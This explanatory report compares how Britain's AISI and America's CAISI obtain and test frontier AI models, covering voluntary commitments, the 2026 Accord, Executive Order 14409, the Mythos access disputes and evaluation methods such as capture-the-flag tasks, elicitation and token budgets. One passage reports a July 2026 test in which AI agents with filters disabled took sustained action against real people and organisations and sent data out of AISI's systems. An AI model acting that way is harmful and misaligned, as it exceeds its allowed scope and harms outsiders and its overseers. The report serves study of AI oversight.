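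The Accord calls for evaluators to be independent but does not define independence. Evaluators had asked for more eleven days earlier in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed. The letter said that a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on what it finds. It also said that evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods and the access they had.

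The Accord became somewhat easier to check in December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and set minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. It is too early to judge the quality of the audits.

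The Accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a step in the opposite direction from Trump's June order on voluntary government review of models before release. The order and the Accord could work together, since a government can test a model while a private auditor checks the company's controls. But Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what government testing is for if companies are to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

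| Document | Who signed | Who tests | Thresholds set in advance? | Must a company hold back a model? | What companies publish | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, with a second round in September | The company and outside experts | No | No | A report on each significant new model in scope | Nobody named |
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Nobody; companies published policies on the same nine areas | The company and independent evaluators, as a suggestion | Suggested | Suggests preparing to pause | Summaries of risk assessments, as a suggestion | External verification, as a suggestion |
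| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | No signatures; ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part | Developers and governments | No | No | No specific duty; governments plan to share results with each other | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, with more later | The company, with outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | Yes, by the company | Yes, if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold | A safety framework and information on how the company applies it | Mainly the company, which must explain any outside role |
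| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | The company; an outside auditor or evaluator assesses its controls | No | No | No duty to publish audit results | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |

### Testing, access and thresholds

The documents differ in what would count as breaking a promise. A promise to test is easy to keep, because a company can run a weak test that finds little, or find a serious problem and release the model anyway. Most of the companies' 2023 promises to the White House about testing were of this kind, although the duty to publish results puts some pressure on them.

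A company that promises access lets an outside team decide how thoroughly to test its model. That team can put more effort into elicitation than the company did, or try attacks the company had not considered. None of the five documents contains a plain promise to give a government a model before release, though the Bletchley statement comes closest.

A promise to act on a threshold limits which models a company can release, but it depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a company says it will hold back any model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. In its own trial, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 15% with it, which is 1.5 times the baseline, so the company releases the model. A government team that put more work into elicitation might have found a success rate of 25%, which is 2.5 times the baseline and over the limit. Nobody outside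 the company could have discovered this without access to the model, and the company would not have been committed to act on it without the threshold.

The companies' promises in the Accord are mostly about management. An auditor could expose the weak trial in this example, but only if the company lets the auditor check both whether it ran the tests and how good they were.

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the companies' promises to the two governments became more alike. Britain used most of the American list, and at Seoul the same companies repeated the whole list and added thresholds. The Accord made the promises diverge again, because it gives the US government a promise of outside audits without thresholds, and Britain is not a party to it. The companies that signed at Seoul have not been released from their promises there, so the Accord adds to them.

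### Have the companies kept their word?

An outsider can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but it is much harder to check whether its red teaming was thorough or its model weights were secure. The Seoul promises are easier to study because they required each company to publish a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. The low scores were due in large part to vague wording, which made it difficult to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

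The study assessed written policies, so these scores do not mean that the typical company broke 82% of its promises. A company may test carefully despite having a thin policy, or ignore an excellent one. But companies could clearly do much better without inventing anything. A promise to act on a threshold loses most of its value if the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has complied.

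Companies can also change their policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all had conditions for halting development and deployment. Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

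There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and that is when the pressure to release a risky model is greatest. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. This probably does not cover giving up the pause, because the clause is about how companies meet the agreed outcomes, and those outcomes include not developing a model whose risks they cannot control.

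### The argument over voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary promises argue first that governments can obtain them quickly. Biden's officials secured the 2023 commitments when Congress had no bill ready, and Reed said they had moved quickly because the technology was developing faster than anything they had seen before. Britain's experience supports this argument, since the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 still do not exist. Promises are also easier to revise than a statute. A law that specifies particular tests could be out of date within a year or two, though one that requires companies to have working controls and let an outsider examine them might last longer.

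The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that voluntary promises may be more enforceable than they look. If a company breaks a public commitment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may be able to take action. This is most plausible for specific promises, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. It would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust". Because the FTC enforces American law, it is of little help to British ministers who want a company to honour its Seoul commitments.

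The promises themselves carry no legal penalty for companies that break them. A company can choose its own auditor and pay for the audit, and the Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access or do without their work. The promises also don't cover new developers that haven't signed. The Cato Institute, though sympathetic to the Accord, shares this last concern and adds that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually apply to them.

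It also raises the less familiar concern that informal rules can leave a government with too much power, whereas a statute would limit the government as well as the companies. The Accord does not say what would happen to a company that falls short, or whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. Officials could respond with a lawsuit or something much more severe, such as export controls, and the company would have no clear standard to appeal to.

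Voluntary promises seem useful as a first step but not enough on their own. They led to outside testing and published frameworks sooner than legislation would have. But the promise to hold back a valuable model is the hardest to keep, because that is where a company has the strongest commercial reason to change its mind.

### State laws in America, and none in Britain

Some American states have turned part of this into law. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. The law lets companies design their own risk management, as the Seoul commitments did, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and lets public bodies verify their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports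 that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the federal government codify recent and pending state laws, an approach called "reverse federalism".

Britain has no equivalent law. Its officials can read what companies publish under California's rules, but they have no similar power to require these disclosures.

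## How each government gets to test a model before release

Before its release, a frontier model runs only on computers its developer controls, so a government that wants to test it has to ask. In both Britain and the United States, the developer can refuse. From 2024 to the spring of 2026, the two countries' institutes both got access through voluntary agreements with many of the same companies. In June 2026 President Trump added a second route for US government access, led by security agencies. By September it was no longer clear whether British testers would see new American models before the US government had finished with them.

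### Britain's voluntary agreements

AISI has no power to make developers hand over a model, so it negotiates with each one. The Bletchley statement endorsed government tests but set no terms for them, and press reports in early 2024 suggested that the leading companies had not given the institute full access to their unreleased models. That had changed for at least one company by November 2024, when AISI and the US AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to the AI Security Institute.

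The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has voluntary agreements with the major developers and receives models from them before deployment, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. It has also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expands an existing partnership. Such memoranda usually record what the two sides intend to do, and courts would not normally enforce them.

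The public cannot easily find out which models AISI has received. A parliamentary question in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". In May another ministerial answer, published by Westminster Brief, described AISI as one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could mean a full test or only a couple of meetings, so the answer does not show that AISI tested every model.

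AISI does not seem to have a guaranteed minimum time with a model either, so it may have to cut its elicitation short.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its capability tests with some of the model's protections switched off. Its *Incident Report*, about a cyber test in July 2026, describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. During that test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered this after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. A developer that gives a tester access to a model in this state relies on the tester's security as well as its own, so it has a legitimate reason to be careful about granting it.

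### Claude Mythos

AISI had its best access in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers can use them.

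The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI released its findings six days after the model's announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms that the tests included multi-step attack simulations and shorter exercises. Six days is very little time to obtain and test a model and write up the results, so AISI probably had it before the announcement. The ministerial answer in May also implied this.

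Other governments had reason to want the same arrangement. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed that governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. AISI gave Britain a third option, though it had no legal power to enforce it.

The next models in the series were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One peer described Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She attributed this to developers' respect for the institute, which is plausible because AISI gives them expert testing they could not easily buy elsewhere. But that respect would do little to protect AISI's access if the US government objected.

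### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier companies.

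CAISI inherited and renegotiated these agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the terms of access changed.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. Meta was not among them, although it later signed the White House Accord. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* gives the main terms:

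- CAISI tests models before deployment, assesses them again afterwards and does joint research with the companies.
- Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for tests related to national security.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an inter-agency group that CAISI convenes.
- Tests can take place in classified environments.

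CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It expects the agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements, which implies that developers learn at least some of the results. Other agencies can see results if their staff take part in the tests, but the public has no right to them.

By May 2026 the two countries had converged considerably on access. Both institutes received unreleased models from several of the same companies and could test them with safeguards off. In both countries, the arrangement depended on the developer's consent. Neither institute had this access when it opened in November 2023. The evidence comes mostly from the institutes and companies, and it does not show whether the institutes received the same versions or had them for the same length of time.

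Microsoft provides the most direct comparison because it announced agreements with both institutes together. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promised to work with both on testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety. The research plans differ somewhat. With CAISI and NIST, Microsoft will develop shared datasets and more reproducible procedures for adversarial testing, building on its own work on detecting compromised models. With AISI, it will study tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, as well as how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive contexts. This last topic fits AISI's continuing interest in how AI influences people, a subject CAISI left out of its list of main risks.

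### Executive Order 14409

The second American route dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the cyber defence of government systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3 deals with unreleased models, and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

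1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
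4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will have early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as the time before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September, two months before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only three days of access would still comply with the order's wording, though officials might be unhappy.

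The order covers fewer risks than either institute does. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. A threshold based on measured ability measures danger more directly than the computation threshold in Biden's order, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the process applies to it. The benchmark is secret, so developers cannot check their own models against it and must begin by asking the government whether a model is covered.

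The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only one of the officials they must consult. The order does not name CAISI, AISI's natural counterpart in Washington, which has a secondary role in this newer process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money.

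The final order was milder than earlier versions. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation chain. An even earlier version would have made the process mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

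Critics worried about both too little government control and too much. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined "covered" too narrowly, or the review was too short. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, feared that the government's say over trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

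The three routes compare as follows:

| | AISI's agreements | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asks for the model | AISI | CAISI | The developer comes forward; the NSA decides whether the model is covered |
| Basis | Voluntary agreements and memoranda | Voluntary agreements with five named companies | Voluntary framework for any developer that joins |
| Time before release | No public minimum | No public minimum | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model |
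| Safeguards | Some filters off | Often reduced or removed | The order leaves this open |
| Who may see the results | AISI, the developer and selected agencies; AISI publishes some | CAISI, other agencies that take part and the developer | Federal agencies; they may share assessments with developers and researchers |

Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model, so the process is voluntary. But the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

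### The export control of June 2026

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the directive told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it was difficult to separate them by nationality. In the Lords debate four days later, a peer claimed that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to comply.

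The US government relaxed the restrictions in stages. By 27 June it had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. According to Kumari, Fable 5 could go on wider release, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved US organisations.

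The directive's wording would have covered AISI's British staff, though it is unclear whether they lost access during those weeks. They did have access in July, because Mythos 5 was involved in the test that went wrong that month. So the US government, or Anthropic with its consent, must have let AISI use a model that was otherwise available only to American organisations.

The episode showed how much British access depended on decisions in Washington. AISI had tested both models before release with the developer's full cooperation, but the US commerce secretary could still have cut off its access overnight with a letter. In July, Oxford researchers told Parliament that the UK could not rely on access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*).

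In the June order, the government invited developers to show it their models voluntarily, but the June directive demonstrated that the government could restrict a model whose abilities worried it. A developer might reasonably become more reluctant to volunteer information, or cooperate fully in the hope of avoiding another directive. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' compliance.

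### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. That morning, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish them.

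Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already taking place. If so, it would mainly formalise existing practice and give the security agencies a larger role. But a developer that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. As of 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists had still found no public definition of a covered frontier model or public criteria for trusted partners.

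The missing criteria also matter for Britain. The order does not mention foreign governments, and it describes trusted partners mainly as a way to strengthen critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether an allied testing institute would count as one. If it did, it would normally have to wait until the US government had had its turn. Otherwise, the developer could share the model with it at any time.

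### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved organisations in Project Glasswing. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times also reported that unnamed British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

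The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, though The Next Web had not independently verified the story when it covered it in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then confirmed the main point in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also wrote that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

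The letter established that AISI did not have the model but did not explain why. Anthropic had given the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic did not withhold its powerful models from all foreign bodies. On 10 September it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web.

On 24 September Politico offered a possible reason. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Its unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, CNA reported. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's account of the Politico story. The official said the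 White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received them.

Bloomberg also reported that the administration had told the two companies to withhold their models until US authorities considered them secure. This makes the story more credible, though the two outlets may have shared some sources. They differ slightly on whether the government "asked" or "told" the companies, but Anthropic may have seen little difference between the two after the June export controls.

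The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. AISI told ITPro that it continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the American request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is likely but unproven, because the date of the request is not public and the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request.

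### Was this the policy for every new model?

The senior official defended the request by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the official meant that AISI never received a new American model before release, the claim is false. De Zoete and the Cabinet Office both said on the record that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. Their statements are much better evidence than an anonymous quotation. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June.

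The official may have meant only that the US government reviews models first. AISI could still test a model before its public release, as long as American agencies had finished their review. The Astra test fits this reading if OpenAI showed the model to the US government before AISI received it. That sequence would also match the June order, which puts federal agencies first and trusted partners second. The public record does not appear to show when the American review of Astra took place or whether it had finished.

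Mythos 5.1 is hard to reconcile with this milder version. Approved American organisations had the model from 1 September, so under the order's sequence the government should have finished its review by then. Yet AISI still did not have the model when de Zoete wrote his letter. The official did mention a second condition, the protection of US systems, and repairing vulnerable software could take much longer than testing a model. But Astra also had strong cyber abilities, and AISI tested it in about the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

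Another explanation is that Anthropic planned to make Mythos 5.1 available only in the US, while OpenAI was preparing Astra for the public. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations, and AISI could still test it. Politico's report also named only OpenAI and Anthropic, though a policy for every frontier model should have applied to Google as well.

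Officials and companies were most likely deciding case by case, perhaps with a general preference that the US should go first. The official's statement makes the practice sound older and more uniform than it was. The request still deserves weight despite the Astra test, because an informal preference can be quite effective when the companies know that the same government restricted a model three months earlier.

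### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. It attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who was by then the AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

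Narayan said publicly the next day that Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that a recent summit with King Charles had helped the conversations. He chose the word "retain" carefully, because ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than the Anthropic one. He also announced that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express.

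The named example is weak evidence that the reversal worked, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The minister did not name a new model from either of those companies or say that AISI had received Argon before its release. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

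Anthropic and AISI continued to work together. According to Kumari, they published analyses of the July incident on 23 October, but that work concerned Mythos 5. There seems to be no public confirmation that AISI has received Mythos 5.1, so the American reversal has had no visible result for this model at least.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the request was publicly known rather than how long it was in force. If the request was also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the restriction had begun by 1 September and lasted at least 40 days.

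### Could Britain make its access more secure?

In the Lords debate in June, one peer argued that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model in the UK. Such a law would help if a developer refused to cooperate for its own reasons. A company that wanted British customers would have to submit its model for testing first, and AISI could insist on having enough time and a version without safeguards.

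A British law covering models on sale in Britain would be less useful in a dispute like the one in September. An American company that received conflicting instructions from the two governments would almost certainly follow those of its own, especially if they came as an export control. It could then comply with the British law by not offering the model in Britain. AISI could not test the model, and criminals or hostile states might still obtain it elsewhere and use it against British targets. Even without a conflict, the law might not cover a model that only American organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1.

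An agreement with the US government could address the problem more directly by guaranteeing AISI a place among the trusted partners or letting it test at the same time as the American agencies. The US would also benefit, because AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and might find flaws that the American testers miss. The argument against simultaneous access is that each additional copy or login gives thieves another opportunity, and that American officials want to repair their own systems before anyone else learns what the model can do. Those concerns could justify a short delay and strict security conditions for AISI, but do not easily justify denying a close ally access to a model that American companies are already using.

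Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, set requirements for the firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure, and do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. This work would remain useful if Washington blocked early access again. But it would not replace pre-release tests, because without early access AISI would be looking for dangerous abilities in models that attackers could already use.

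## How each institute runs its tests

Once an institute has obtained a model, it must decide what to measure and how much effort to spend on it. At first AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to reduce the risk of manipulation, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It has since published many of its budgets, scores and software tools.

The most detailed American accounts of testing methods cover Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can download without anyone's permission. In the first of these tests, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. AISI's best-documented tests measure how well the newest American models attack computer networks, while CAISI's mostly measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. CAISI may work differently when it tests unreleased American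 models under its agreements with their developers.

### Choosing the risk

AISI tries to base its tests on a specific route to harm, an approach that its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls risk modelling. Staff map out how an ability, such as writing code, could lead to real damage, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then design tests to match. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type. AISI also wanted to decide in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold, but in 2024 it had only begun that work.

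CAISI's published evaluations start from a comparison between countries, as Trump's AI Action Plan requested. The 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and also covered cost and adoption. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Equal weights make sense for tracking a technological race, where general ability matters. But they make the overall score a poor guide to danger, because a model can raise its score by getting better at school mathematics contests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, includes a separate estimate of cyber ability that is closer to what AISI measures.

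### Building or borrowing the tasks

Both institutes use capture-the-flag challenges to test models' hacking ability. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, which makes scoring easy to automate. The UK's AI Security Institute sorts its challenges into four levels and says the hardest typically requires at least ten years of experience.

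Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack chains many steps together. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack that runs from reconnaissance to full control. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI warns that both are easier than many real targets, because nobody defends the network and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Success shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in. AISI is now building simulations with active defences.

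CAISI borrows more of its tasks. Its CTF-Archive benchmark consists of 285 difficult challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University. ExploitBench, which came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI also has its own private tests, including PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

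Outsiders can check a result on a public benchmark, but the answers may have leaked into a model's training data. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but so could a developer's preference for tests on which its model does well. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, to guard against the suspicion that it had chosen them selectively.

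### Setting up the model with Inspect

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it has to act as an agent, with a program that passes its commands to software tools, returns the output and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Evaluators call this program a scaffold.

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a testing framework it developed and then released as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, long exchanges, tools, agent scaffolds and grading by other models, so a team does not have to rewrite these parts for each test.

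CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for its agentic tests of both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The agent follows a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect and used an implementation of a science benchmark from AISI's public collection. The US institute therefore runs some of its tests on software that its UK counterpart wrote. Neither institute had such a framework in November 2023, so their tools have converged, and this is perhaps the best-documented convergence in their methods.

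The two institutes put different amounts of work into adapting the test set-up to each model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, gives a checklist covering prompts, tools, pilot studies and fixing obvious failures. Researchers record both what worked and what did not. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

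CAISI relies more on a standard agent and the developer's recommended settings. That is reasonable for ranking models, because putting more effort into one model would favour it. But a developer's advice can change a score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. A determined attacker might find further improvements that neither Z.ai nor CAISI tried. AISI faces the same trade-off, and uses a simple scaffold to compare cyber scores over several years.

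The institutes may also differ in how many safeguards they remove. For its capability tests in July 2026, CAISI used versions of three American models that lacked system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, but kept their trained refusals. AISI lists circumventing safeguards and fine-tuning among its elicitation methods. If AISI uses these methods on a model that CAISI tests with its refusals intact, it may find more capability than CAISI does.

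CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that it did the same in 2025. To check for errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Customers of Z.ai's own service may still see different behaviour, especially if the company adds filters.

### Fixing the budget

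Testers limit how long an agent can work, usually by counting tokens. The two institutes use very different limits:

| Test | Institute | Limit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag, two easier levels | AISI | 2.5 million tokens |
| Capture-the-flag, two harder levels | AISI | 50 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | AISI | 100 million tokens |
| CTF-Archive and PortBench | CAISI | 1 million weighted tokens |
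| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | CAISI | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 300 messages from the model |

CAISI's token limits are numerically much smaller than AISI's, but the units differ. CAISI uses a weighted total that counts tokens the model writes in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%. Total input can be far larger than new input because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 tokens of new material, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million, the weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000, which is within CAISI's limit of one million. A plain count is about 20 million. AISI's figures appear to be plain totals, so converting one institute's limit into the other's requires knowing how much each agent reread.

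Evidence that token budgets affect test results comes mainly from AISI. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* added that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit mostly hides success on the hardest tasks.

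AISI found that newer models make better use of a larger token budget. A low budget can therefore narrow the measured gap between an older model and a newer one, even if both get the same budget. CAISI holds budgets and scaffolds constant to make its comparisons fair, but its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind may still depend partly on the budget it chose.

Staff time is limited too, especially before a release. In 2024 AISI was piloting tests in three tiers. The first tier, automated tests, would take a few days. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of manual testing, and a large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert red teaming or trials with human volunteers. The danger is that if the automated tests missed a worrying ability, nobody would start the slower tests that could find it.

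### One attempt or ten

Repeated attempts can change a score as much as a larger budget. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. With one attempt, its expected score is 20%. If testers allow ten attempts and count the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 = 1 − 0.107 = 0.893,

or about 89%. The model is the same in both cases.

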